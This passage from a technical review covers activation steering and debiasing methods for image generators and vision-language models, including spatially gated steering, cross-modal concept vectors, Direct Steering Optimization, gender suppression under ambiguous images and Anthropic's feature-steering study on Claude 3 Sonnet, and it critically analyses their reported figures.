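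On FLUX, the method reduced racial deviation for 29 of the 30 occupations, but increased it for "chief" from 0.116 to 0.315. The results for gender were less consistent, and five occupations, including lawyers and accountants, became more skewed. The gender deviation for CEOs stayed at 0.987, although the method had assigned about half the CEOs to be women.

Sambandham and Schön define these deviation figures as counts of faces, but they may have used one label per image instead. Every gender figure they give for an individual occupation is a multiple of 1/75, which is what we'd expect from one label for each of the 150 images. Counting the roughly 450 faces per occupation would also produce values in between. If each image did get a single label, the figures are hard to interpret, because one label can't describe a picture of two men and two women.

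The racial figures may have the same problem. A deviation of 0.299 means that one group received either 47% of the labels or under 3%. The margin of error, 0.007, is too small for the 47% case, so one group must have received under 3%. If each picture was counted under only one group, people from that group could still have appeared in many pictures counted under another, and the overall balance might be better than the table suggests. This matters less for embedding arithmetic, because its pictures more often show a single group.

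The human ratings don't depend on these counts. In 65 online sessions, people compared pairs of pictures without knowing which method made them. The table shows how often they chose spatially gated steering, counting each tie as half a choice.

| Compared with | More diverse | Better match with the caption | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.5% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Embedding arithmetic | 90.5% | 89.4% | 75.6% |
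| FairImagen | 88.8% | 45.8% | 46.8% |

Raters clearly saw the extra diversity but didn't prefer the edited pictures to the unedited ones. The edited pictures scored slightly lower, but chance could explain the differences. Raters thought embedding arithmetic's pictures fitted the captions poorly, which supports the drop in prompt match on FLUX.

The researchers point to examples in which nurses keep their scrubs and sheriffs keep their badges, but nobody measured whether clothing changed. As with EFA, the outline doesn't prevent changes to a person's clothes.

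### Computing cost and explicit requests

Embedding arithmetic takes almost no extra computation, because it only adds one vector before generation starts. Spatially gated steering on FLUX needs six extra runs of the denoiser per person. On one graphics card, FLUX took 7.8 seconds for an unedited picture, 12.3 seconds with two people to steer, 14.6 with three and 16.8 with four. The slowdown could be greater on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where steering was most accurate in the researchers' tests when applied for 20 of the 28 steps. For three people, that would add 60 runs to the usual 28, or about three times as much computation in total.

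The method also ignores any gender or race specified in the prompt. For "four male doctors", it still assigns each doctor a group at random, so it would steer about half of them toward being women. Sambandham and Schön suggest adding a component that reads the prompt and switches off steering for people whose group the user has specified, but they haven't built or tested it. Such a component would also have to recognize prompts that imply a gender without naming one. When Fu and colleagues tested FairImagen on "the King of France" and "the Pope", it still produced mostly men, while adding genders to the prompts by hand produced some women.

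### Models without a pooled embedding

Newer generators may not have the pooled prompt embedding that these methods edit. Black Forest Labs (2025) released FLUX.2 in November 2025 with a Mistral-3 model that reads both text and images. According to *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), that model supplies the text input to the denoiser. *ImageTTS* (2026) describes a smaller version, FLUX.2-klein, which uses a Qwen3 language model as its text encoder. The paper describes the layers that rescale and shift the tokens as receiving the time step, and does not mention a pooled prompt embedding.

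An edit to such a model has to go into the token embeddings instead. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026) steers prompt embeddings in FLUX.2 Klein, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image, using a mask that covers the positions from the end of the prompt onward. It is about human values, not demographic balance. Spatially gated steering could in principle use token-level vectors too, because its masks only require a steered prediction for each person. But its outlining network has to learn each model's attention maps, and the researchers already had to train a second network for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

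## UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid: carrying a concept vector from text to images

The steering vectors for FLUX changed the prompt's embedding, which then guided a separate image network. A unified multimodal model uses the same weights to generate text and images, so a vector found by comparing sentences might also work when added directly to an image's tokens. A developer could then build a vector for "female" from pairs of sentences, which are much easier to produce than matched pairs of pictures.

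*Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether concept vectors transfer from text to images, though not for gender or race. It used three models that produce both text and images one token at a time, UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). UniAR's image tokens come from an encoder aligned with language, while Emu3.5 and Liquid use visual tokenizers that learned to reconstruct pixels.

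### Building a vector from sentences or from pictures

The experiment covered eight concepts, each with two opposite ends: emotion (sad or happy), age (young or old), cleanness (clean or dirty), chaos (peaceful or chaotic), size (small or large), depth (far or near), position (left or right) and color (blue or red).

For each concept, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of sentences such as "a chef is sad" and "a chef is happy", and averaged the differences between the activations at the last word. They also made 100 pairs of pictures. An image model drew a neutral scene, and an editing model changed it towards each end of the concept, for example by making the same person look sadder or happier. For pictures, they averaged the activations over all the image tokens before taking the difference. They scaled every vector to length 1, so the strength of the edit depended only on α.

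To steer an image, they added the vector to each image token as the model generated it, but not to the prompt. To steer text, they added it to each new token and to the words in the prompt that named the subject. In both cases they added it in four neighboring layers, or eight in Emu3.5, which has about twice as many layers.

Each concept had 20 test prompts that were neutral about it. For example, one emotion prompt described a portrait of a person with short hair and a neutral expression. For text generation, the model had to describe a day in the city and include the same subject.

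### How recovery is calculated

A language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, judged the results. It received the steered and unsteered outputs for the same prompt in random order and was asked which showed more of one randomly chosen end of the concept, such as happiness. It had to call a tie unless the difference was obvious. A correct choice scored 1, and a wrong choice or a tie scored 0.

Zeng and colleagues compared the judge with the majority view of three people on 320 separate pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. If the judge and the majority would agree on a third of the pairs by chance, they actually agreed on about 75%. This is good enough for comparing averages, but small differences between vectors could come from the judge's errors.

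The effect of a vector is its average score across all the strengths tested. Recovery then compares a transferred vector with one built in the same medium as the output:

recovery on images = effect of the text vector on images ÷ effect of the image vector on images

Suppose the image vector for emotion has an average score of 0.80 on pictures and the text vector has 0.60. Recovery is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75, so the text vector has three quarters of the image vector's effect. Recovery on text is the image vector's average score on text divided by the text vector's.

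This comparison uses the two vectors at different strengths. For each combination of model and medium, the researchers chose a range of strengths that ended just past the point where outputs broke down. For images in Liquid, they applied text vectors at up to three times the strength of image vectors. Recovery therefore compares how much each vector can do before it ruins the output.

### What transferred in UniAR

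In UniAR's middle layers, transferred vectors recovered 84% of the effect on images and 74% of the effect on text. The table's last column gives the cosine similarity between the text and image vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if their directions are unrelated.

| Concept | Recovery on images | Recovery on text | Similarity of the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
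| Age | 1.29 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Cleanness | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Chaos | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Size | 0.73 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Depth | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Left or right | 0.07 | – | −0.02 |
| Color | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The 84% average includes left-right position, but the 74% average excludes it because even the text vector had almost no effect on text for that concept. Excluding it from both would raise recovery on images to 95% and widen the gap between the two directions of transfer.

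Left-right position was the clearest failure. In UniAR, the image vector moved objects across a picture with moderate success, but the text vector did not. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, even image vectors mostly failed, so there was little effect for a text vector to reproduce.

UniAR represents text and images very differently. In its middle layers, the average happy picture was 53 times closer to the average sad picture than to the average happy sentence. Transfer may still work because a steering vector only needs the direction from sad to happy, which was partly similar in text and images. Across UniAR's concepts and layers, text vectors generally transferred better when they were more similar to the matching image vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Depth was an exception, because its text and image vectors were almost unrelated and transfer still worked well. A researcher therefore can't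 rule out transfer just by comparing the vectors.

Steering also damaged the outputs, especially text. Averaged over the three models, the effect on text peaked at about 40% of the maximum strength, where fluency had fallen to three quarters of its normal level. At 60% of the maximum strength, the vectors had over 90% of their full effect on images, and the images' coherence score was still about 90% of normal.

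### When recovery is above 1

In the other two models, text vectors often steered images better than image vectors did. The table shows average recovery at three depths in each model.

| Model | Layers | Recovery on images | Recovery on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | Early | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| UniAR | Middle | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| UniAR | Late | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Emu3.5 | Early | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Emu3.5 | Middle | 1.23 | 0.59 |
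| Emu3.5 | Late | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Liquid | Early | 1.07 | 0.37 |
| Liquid | Middle | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| Liquid | Late | 1.24 | 0.91 |

Recovery is the text vector's effect divided by the image vector's effect, so a recovery of 1.29 does not necessarily mean a stronger text vector than a recovery of 0.84. A text vector with an effect of 0.48 has a recovery of 0.6 if the image vector's effect is 0.80, and 1.2 if the image vector's effect is 0.40. Zeng and colleagues think weak image vectors explain most of the high recoveries. In the middle layers, image vectors had an average effect on images of 0.83 in UniAR, compared with 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid.

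Multiplying these averages by the recovery figures roughly estimates how well the text vectors worked on images. The result is about 0.70 in UniAR and 0.55 in the other two models, so UniAR probably had the strongest transferred effect even though it had the lowest recovery on images.

A second measure supports this. For each test prompt, the researchers made two edited versions of the unsteered picture, one towards each end of the concept, and calculated which the steered picture resembled more, on a scale from 0 to 100. UniAR's pictures moved furthest, while those from Emu3.5 and Liquid moved only a few points. However, UniAR's text vector for size did not move this score, which casts doubt on the recovery of 0.73 calculated from the judge's choices.

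Recovery on text in Emu3.5 and Liquid was much lower, except in the late layers. In Emu3.5's late layers, high figures for color (1.81) and emotion (1.59) raise the average, while recovery was 0.52 for age and 0.38 for cleanness.

The choice of models may also have favored transfer. In an appendix, Zeng and colleagues say they started with Janus and UniToken, which produced distorted faces, and also tried BAGEL. They moved to UniAR after quick tests in which some concepts that had failed in earlier models, such as depth, began to work. They had good reasons to want a model that produced good images and shared its weights, but the results may not be typical of unified models.

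### Formal language and formal clothes

Some concepts, such as formality, exist mainly in language, so it's less obvious what their vectors should do to a picture. Zeng and colleagues built a formality vector from pairs such as "I gotta go" and "I need to go". As expected, using it to steer UniAR's text towards formal language cut contractions from 49 to 0 over 20 prompts.

They then added the same vector to image tokens, using prompts that didn't mention clothing or formality. A person at a desk now wore a suit, a pair of shoes became dress shoes, and the laundry in a basket became neatly stacked. Steering towards colloquial language made the scenes warmer and more cluttered. The sentence pairs contained no instruction about suits or laundry, so the model must have linked formal language to formal clothes and neatness during training.

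A vector built from English sentences and their French translations had a similar effect. It gave houses mansard roofs, turned a parked car into a vintage one, and made people look more feminine. The change in people is the result most relevant to bias, because a vector meant to change language also changed how the model depicted gender. The researchers describe it from looking at the pictures and give no count.

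Associations also carried over from images to text. A vector for low image resolution made UniAR's text shorter and vaguer, with phrases such as "not sure what I'm doing". Other vectors of the same size, including random ones, shortened the text much less or not at all.

Unified Concept Editing changed the houses in its pictures for a similar reason. Using carefully matched sentences doesn't avoid the problem, because a vector built from sentences that differ in one word can still encode clothing, rooms or gender.

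### Why edited facts mostly stayed in the text

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, found much weaker transfer when they edited facts. They used knowledge editing, which adjusts some of a model's weights to change its answer to a particular factual question. For example, they edited a model to answer that apples are blue, then asked it to draw an apple without naming the color in the prompt.

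Their benchmark has 2,971 such edits. About a third concern attributes such as color, material and shape, and the rest concern relations such as a person's occupation or a building's location. The researchers applied three editing methods to the language side of three unified models (Ovis-U1, BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2), then used another model to check whether each picture showed the new fact.

BLIP3o-4B had the best overall result for images, with 18.5% of its pictures showing the new fact. The same edits succeeded 76.3% of the time in text. Gao and colleagues also report text success of up to about 92% for relation edits in OmniGen2, but only 13% of the pictures for those edits showed the new fact.

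Some of this gap comes from wording. The text test counted an edit as successful if the model's most likely next token after the exact phrase used for editing was the first token of the new answer. When the researchers placed the same object in a realistic scene, success in text fell by roughly 70%. An edit that fails when the wording changes would probably also fail on many image prompts, even if the model used all the same internal representations for text and images.

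The rest seems to depend on how the parts of the model connect. All three models generate images with a separate diffusion network. In Ovis-U1, a fixed layer compresses the language model's signal before it reaches that network and appears to remove much of the edit. When Gao and colleagues had the edited model first write out its knowledge of the subject, then added that text to the image prompt, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 28.3% in Ovis-U1 but only from 18.5% to 19.3% in BLIP3o-4B.

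These results don't contradict those of Zeng and colleagues, because the experiments differ in several ways. Zeng and colleagues added their vector directly to the image tokens, so its effect didn't have to transfer from text to images. They used models that generate images and text with the same weights, and they could increase the vector's strength until the picture changed. Their judge only had to decide whether the steered picture clearly showed more of the concept than the unsteered one. An apple that had turned from red to purple could pass that test, while Gao and colleagues required a blue apple.

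The effects of further training can also fail to transfer, as mostly happened with recognition training in VILA-U. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning BAGEL and OmniGen2 on understanding tasks greatly improved their scores on those tasks but left image generation almost unchanged.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) tested transfer by leaving concepts out of part of a model's training. A model that had seen a color only in understanding tasks could not draw it, although color vectors transferred almost perfectly to images in UniAR. Spatial relations did transfer from understanding to drawing in the training experiment, but steering for left and right failed. The experiments test different things, since UniAR had already learned to draw red and blue and the vector only had to make one of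 them more likely.

### Transfer in one direction

Zeng and colleagues also report that an earlier steering study, *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?* (Wang and Li, 2026), found that text vectors transferred well to images but image vectors had little effect on text.

Wang and Li mainly studied BAGEL. According to *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026), each layer of BAGEL has one set of weights for text and understanding and another used only for generating images, and image generation runs both sets. A direction found in text therefore lies in a part of the network that also helps generate images, while a direction found during image generation may depend on weights that BAGEL doesn't use when it writes text.

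Separate weights can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and Li also found limited transfer to text in models that generate everything token by token. Their method also differed from that of Zeng and colleagues in two ways. Wang and Li built both kinds of vector from short text inputs, while Zeng and colleagues built image vectors from edited pictures. Wang and Li also measured the effect on text with closed questions, which leave less room for a mood or visual detail to appear than a free description of a day in the city.

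The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Zeng and colleagues found an average recovery of 1.04 on images and 0.68 on text across all three models and all layer ranges, so transfer from text to images was also easier in their tests.

### Shifting a concept is not balancing a group

Zeng and colleagues steered concepts such as age and emotion, but not gender or race. They also didn't count how often different groups appeared before and after an edit.

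Their measure could not detect balance. Suppose a model draws 20 doctors who all look about 40, and a vector makes them all look 70. The judge could score this as 20 successes out of 20, although the doctors are no more varied in age than before. A "female" vector could also score highly by making every male doctor look obviously more feminine but still like a man, or by turning all 20 doctors into women.

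A researcher could test a gender vector built from sentences much like the token weights suggested for DALL-E mini, by choosing the vector's direction at random for each picture and counting the perceived gender of the people shown. It would also be worth testing vectors unrelated to gender, because the French vector affected the people in UniAR's pictures.

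## Vision-language models: steering the choice of who is the doctor

Vision-language models take pictures as input and answer in text. They can favor one gender when they choose between people in a picture, even though they don't have to invent a person as an image generator does. For example, a blind user might ask which person in a room is the doctor, and the model might keep picking the man.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple built a test around this choice and developed Direct Steering Optimization (DSO), a steering method to balance it. They released the work in December 2025 and published a revised version in 2026.

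### A man, a woman and one job

Each question shows the model a man and a woman in random order and asks "Who is the doctor?" or, in a second version, which of them to hire as a doctor. The ambiguous cases measure bias: both people have the same occupation, so either answer is right. The clear cases check that the model can still do the task, since the two occupations differ and only one answer is right.

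The main image dataset, *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023), is synthetic. It contains 171,000 image-caption pairs made with Stable Diffusion, in sets that show the same subject and change only attributes such as race and gender. Monteiro Paes and colleagues picked one picture of a man and one of a woman for each question, but they don't say whether both came from the same set. If Stable Diffusion gives male doctors more medical equipment, a model could choose the man because of the equipment.

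Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that the models were free to answer "both" but did so in less than 1% of outputs, and in less than 5% even when the prompt explicitly offered that option. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful also makes them decisive.

### How opposite errors cancel

Let p be the share of a model's answers for one occupation that match the stereotype, according to US workforce statistics. The difference between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical answers is

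Δ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The stereotype gap is the average of Δ over all occupations. Per-occupation bias is the average of |Δ|, which ignores the sign. Suppose a model picks the man 90% of the time, whatever the occupation.

| Occupation | Picks the man | Stereotypical answers | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 90% | 90% | +0.8 |
| Nurse | 90% | 10% | −0.8 |

The stereotype gap is zero, because the stereotypical answers about carpenters cancel the counter-stereotypical ones about nurses. Per-occupation bias is 0.8, or 80%.

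This also happens with real models. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, whom to hire, its stereotype gap was only 0.8%, but its per-occupation bias was 36.7%.

### Standard steering vectors often failed

The researchers first tried two existing steering methods. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) uses the averaging recipe for steering vectors, here to contrast stereotypical answers with counter-stereotypical ones. Inference-time intervention (ITI) makes a similar change in the attention layers. For each method, they chose the strength that gave the lowest per-occupation bias without breaking the model.

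The table shows results for "Who is the doctor?" and the same question about other occupations. General accuracy is the score on MMMU, a multiple-choice exam with pictures that covers subjects from science to art.

| Model | Method | Stereotype gap | Per-occupation bias | Accuracy on clear cases | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Unsteered | 18.3% | 26.5% | 95.4% | 46.7% |
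| Gemma-3-12B | CAA | 8.2% | 30.9% | 90.3% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | ITI | 15.5% | 25.1% | 94.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Unsteered | 17.7% | 32.7% | 95.7% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | CAA | 15.9% | 31.1% | 94.2% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | ITI | 5.0% | 21.8% | 94.0% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Unsteered | 18.0% | 25.8% | 96.5% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CAA | 22.4% | 28.5% | 96.5% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ITI | 20.8% | 29.3% | 96.3% | 42.3% |

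On Gemma-3-12B, CAA more than halved the stereotype gap, but per-occupation bias rose and general accuracy fell by 10 points, so the smaller gap alone is not enough to call the edit a success. CAA raised per-occupation bias in four of the five models tested. ITI reduced this bias substantially only in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where general accuracy also fell by 11 points.

This is probably because a fixed shift pushes every occupation the same way. In the hiring test with Gemma-3-12B, for example, CAA moved the stereotype gap from 0.8% to −13.2% and raised per-occupation bias from 36.7% to 65.4%. Accuracy on clear cases barely changed.

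Telling each model that it was "an unbiased person" did little better. It left per-occupation bias almost unchanged in four of the models and raised it from 30.2% to 39.2% in Llama 3.2 11B Vision.

Steering vectors can still work for simpler goals. *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time with Non-Contrastive Visual Attribute Steering* (Ratzlaff, 2025) reports that they made models less likely to mention protected attributes such as race when writing about a picture. This goal is simpler because a model can meet it by leaving the attribute out, whereas the doctor test requires it to choose someone.

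### Rewarding the less common answer

DSO learns its edit by trial and error. It acts on layer normalization, a step that rescales the activations at many points in the network, and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each of these activations, Monteiro Paes and colleagues learn a factor to multiply it by and an amount to add. A strength λ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the learned change to apply, so a developer can adjust the edit without retraining it.

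During training, the model answers 600 ambiguous questions. Each answer gets a reward of −1 if it matches the model's current majority choice for that occupation and +1 if it goes against it.

If the model gives the stereotypical answer 90% of the time, the average reward is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If it gives that answer only 30% of the time, the counter-stereotypical answer is now the majority, so the rewards switch and the average is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. In both cases, the average reward is

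−|2p − 1| = −|Δ|

Maximizing the reward is therefore the same as minimizing per-occupation bias.

The learned factors and amounts are the same for every prompt, but their effect can differ between occupations because a factor changes a large activation more than a small one, and the changes pass through many layers.

Training also penalizes the total size of the changes to keep them sparse. DSO alters less than 0.005% of the model's parameters, but that is partly because layer normalization has few parameters. To get nearly the full reduction in bias, the researchers still had to change about 60% of the activations that DSO can act on.

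For more than two groups, they proposed a reward of −1 for choosing the most favored group, +1 for the least favored and 0 for any other. They proved that this minimizes the difference between the highest and lowest shares, but they tested race with only two groups, white and Black workers. In that test, bias fell steadily in two models as λ increased.

### Weak and strong steering

The researchers report DSO at full strength and at a weaker setting chosen to keep general accuracy close to the original.

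| Model | Strength λ | Per-occupation bias | Accuracy on clear cases | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 | 25.8% | 96.5% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.2 | 15.4% | 95.7% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1 | 8.7% | 80.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0 | 26.9% | 92.4% | 40.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.4 | 23.5% | 90.5% | 41.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1 | 10.7% | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 | 26.5% | 95.4% | 46.7% |
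| Gemma-3-12B | 0.8 | 19.3% | 95.9% | 48.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 15.0% | 95.4% | 47.3% |

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, weak steering removed about two fifths of the bias with little loss in performance. Full-strength steering removed two thirds, but the model then chose the wrong person in one in five cases where the answer was clear.

Some of the drop in bias at full strength may come from guessing. A model that ignored the pictures and guessed at random would have no bias, but would get only half the clear cases right. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B guessed in 35% of cases and behaved as before in the rest, its accuracy on clear cases would fall to about 80% and its bias to about 17%. Guessing could therefore account for roughly half of the drop, but it can't explain the result at λ = 0.2, where accuracy hardly changed.

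The lowest scores are also close to the minimum the test can measure. The published margins of error suggest around 100 answers per occupation. With a sample that size, a model that chose at random would still score about 8%, so a score of 8.7% may mean almost no measurable bias was left.

How much steering reduces accuracy depends on the model and the pictures. In the main test, Gemma-3-12B kept its accuracy on clear cases at full strength. On a second set of pictures, GenderBias-VL, full strength cut its bias from 35.0% to 19.6%, but accuracy on clear cases fell from 96.8% to 72.5%. That drop did not show up in the general exam, where accuracy rose slightly to 47.1%.

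The edit did carry over to new wording. The researchers trained it with one prompt and tested it with four others, and bias still fell steadily as they increased λ.

### The same method on text

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested DSO on text-only language models. The models had to decide which of two workers a pronoun referred to, in both ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. Per-occupation bias was higher than with pictures, at 60.4% in Qwen2.5-3B. The standard steering vector helped more than it had with pictures, reducing bias to 34.1%, and DSO at full strength reduced it to 5.9%.

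The reported accuracy on clear sentences rose from 88.5% to 99.7%, but the share of "don't know" answers to the same sentences rose from 13.6% to 45.6%, so the accuracy figure must leave those answers out. When they are included, the share of clear sentences that the model got right fell from about 76% to 54%. The larger Qwen2.5-7B fell only from about 87% to 82% on this measure, while its bias fell from 53.5% to 6.6%.

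### What the bound on lost capability covers

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a limit on how much an edit can change a model's average score. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the steered model's answer probabilities P have moved from the original model's probabilities Q:

KL = Σ P(y) log [P(y) ÷ Q(y)]

It is zero if the probabilities are unchanged. The limit is

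change in average score ≤ σ√(2 × KL)

Here σ describes how widely the original model's scores can vary. For accuracy, where each answer scores 0 or 1, σ is at most ½. Accuracy can therefore change by at most 10 percentage points at a divergence of 0.02, but by up to 100 points, the full range, at a divergence of 2.

The bound is useful only when steering is weak. The method allows a cap on the divergence during training, but the researchers did not use one because bias kept falling at divergences as high as 64. They rely on the user to keep λ low.

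The divergence also has to be measured on the same kind of questions as the score. The researchers plot it for the occupation test, and a small value there doesn't guarantee that a model will do as well on an exam or in a conversation, so a developer would have to measure the divergence on those uses too before applying the bound to them.

Finally, the bound applies to an average, so a loss of 2 points overall could come from a loss of 20 points on a tenth of the questions, such as those about one occupation or one group of people.

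### Workers whose gender is hidden

The pictures in the doctor test show who is a man and who is a woman. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) instead studies pictures of workers whose gender isn't visible, such as people in full protective gear or seen from behind. The researchers generated more than 800 of these images across 15 occupations, and a person checked every one.

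The researchers asked four open models to describe what the person was doing, and three of the models almost never mentioned gender. The researchers then asked each model to guess "male" or "female" in one word. The table shows how often the models answered "male".

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
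| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

The models usually guessed "male" even for hairdressers, but not for makeup artists. A measure like the stereotype gap would partly hide this tendency to guess "male", because the guesses match the stereotype for firefighters and go against it for hairdressers.

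### Reading gender from the image tokens

To find out whether the models' internal states leaned the same way, Marin-Llobet and colleagues developed a score called LALS. They collected equal numbers of female words, such as "mother" and "actress", and male words, such as "father" and "actor". At each layer, they mapped every image token's activation into the words' embedding space and found the 20 nearest words. The token's score is the number of female words minus the number of male words, divided by 20, so a token with 14 female and 6 male neighbors scores 0.4. A picture's score is the average over the 5% of tokens with the strongest scores in either direction.

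Several checks suggest that the score picks up gender. It was close to zero for pictures without people, and it nearly vanished when the researchers shuffled the "male" and "female" labels on the words. It also correlated moderately (0.52) with a separate classifier trained on pictures of visible men and women.

The internal score and the answers both leaned male for firefighters and, overall, female for makeup artists and nurses. But for florists, hairdressers and some other occupations, the score leaned female in the middle layers while most answers were "male". In these cases, the female lean collapsed towards the last layer, whereas male leans lasted to the end. No occupation had a male-leaning internal score and mostly female answers.

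The mismatch is clearer for some occupations than others. Preschool teachers count as a mismatch because just over half of the answers (53% across the four models) were "male".

A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning already showed most of the pattern, so later training seems to have strengthened it rather than created it. The score also depended on clothing. A pink hat roughly halved the male lean for construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female lean for nurses relative to blue scrubs.

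"Suppress" may be too strong for the late collapse. These models produce their answer from the last text position, which can draw on the image tokens at every earlier layer. Changes to the image tokens in the final layer can't affect the answer. The collapse could therefore be a sign that the model has finished using those tokens, although this wouldn't explain why only the female lean fades.

### Removing and adding the gender direction

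Marin-Llobet and colleagues intervened on these internal states in two small experiments. In the first, they took the difference between the average embeddings of female and male words and projected it out of the image tokens at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, where the female lean peaked. They used 20 pictures per occupation.

The share of "female" guesses fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers and from 45% to 30% for pilots, and stayed at zero for firefighters. So the model uses the female signal in its middle layers and defaults to "male" without it. Similarly, when researchers removed gender from the prompt in image generators, the denoiser still drew men.

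The second experiment added a female direction computed from pictures in which women and men were visible. For three occupations that had shown the mismatch, the share of "female" guesses in Qwen2-VL rose from about 22% to 100% as the strength of the added direction increased. In LLaVA, it reached about 97% before the text began to break down. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect, so simply disturbing the model does not explain the change.

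The researchers don't present either experiment as a way to reduce bias, and they point out that answering "female" every time replaces one default with another. When nothing in the picture shows a person's gender, "I can't tell" would be a better answer than guessing male and female equally often.

One way to limit side effects is to edit only the pictures that need it, which the captioning version of BioPro does with a threshold. Lin and colleagues set the threshold to correct as many neutral pictures as possible without changing most of those with explicit gender cues. DSO applies the same learned change to clear and ambiguous pictures, which may be why strong steering can damage the clear cases.

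### A sensitive layer isn't always a good place to edit

In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a layer with a large effect on the answers, like layer 16 in Qwen2-VL, is a good place for an edit that reduces bias. They used another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and asked the model whether a photograph showed, for example, a female doctor when the doctor was a man. To measure how sensitive each layer was to gender, they replaced some of its activations with those from the question that named the right gender, and recorded how much the answer changed.

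They then weakened six layers one at a time and measured how much the bias score improved from its starting value of 0.326. Weakening the second most sensitive layer improved the score by only 0.003, while weakening the first layer of the vision encoder, which was about half as sensitive, improved it by 0.183. Zhao and colleagues report a weak correlation of 0.33 between sensitivity and improvement, but their published values for the six layers give about −0.18. With only six layers, neither correlation is strong evidence about other models.

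The large improvements in the vision layers may not be real either. The bias score measures how readily the model answers "yes" to questions that name the wrong gender. The model would get a perfect score if weakening the vision encoder left it unable to see the picture and it answered "no" to every question.

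## Claude 3 Sonnet: side effects of steering bias features

An edit can improve a bias score by damaging the model, so researchers also need to test what else it changes. In an early detailed test of this kind, Anthropic researchers strengthened and weakened 29 features in the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and measured the effects on both bias and general ability (*Evaluating feature steering*, 2024). Most of the features were related to bias or politics.

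The features came from a sparse autoencoder, the tool that SAE Debias later applied to image prompts. A few months before the experiment, Anthropic had amplified a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to talk about the bridge. Steering features related to bias had less predictable effects.

### Turning 29 features up and down

The researchers chose features by their descriptions, such as "Gender stereotypes, sexist beliefs" and "Political neutrality, non-partisanship". They also included features for agreement, refusal and Asian food. To steer the model, they multiplied one feature's direction by a steering factor between −20 and 20 and added the result to the model's activations. They did this both while the model read the question and while it answered, so some effects could come from a change in how it read the question.

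The study measured bias with two tests. BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups, covers nine kinds of bias, including age, gender and disability. The other test asked for opinions on abortion and immigration. The study measured general ability with MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, and PubMedQA, a test of medical knowledge. The model answered each question ten times.

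For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy stayed fairly close to normal at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The results for PubMedQA were similar. Anthropic calls the range from −5 to 5 the "sweet spot" and used it for the bias tests.

### Effects on the expected topic and on others

The table shows some of the changes as the steering factor rose from −5 to 5. The figures for abortion and immigration are percentage points. The post doesn't specify whether the figures for gender and age bias are too.

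| Feature | What the researchers measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | Up 50% |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | Down 47% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | Up 21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | Changed by 3.9% |
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | Up 10% |
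| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | Up 13% |

Steering the pro-life feature changed answers about abortion, as its label suggests. But it also changed answers about immigration, and by much more than steering the feature that responds to claims about immigrants taking jobs did.

Turning up the "gender bias awareness" feature increased gender bias, which a developer might have hoped it would reduce, and increased age bias even more. Anthropic suggests that the model may have overemphasized gender in its answers, which counted as bias on the test.

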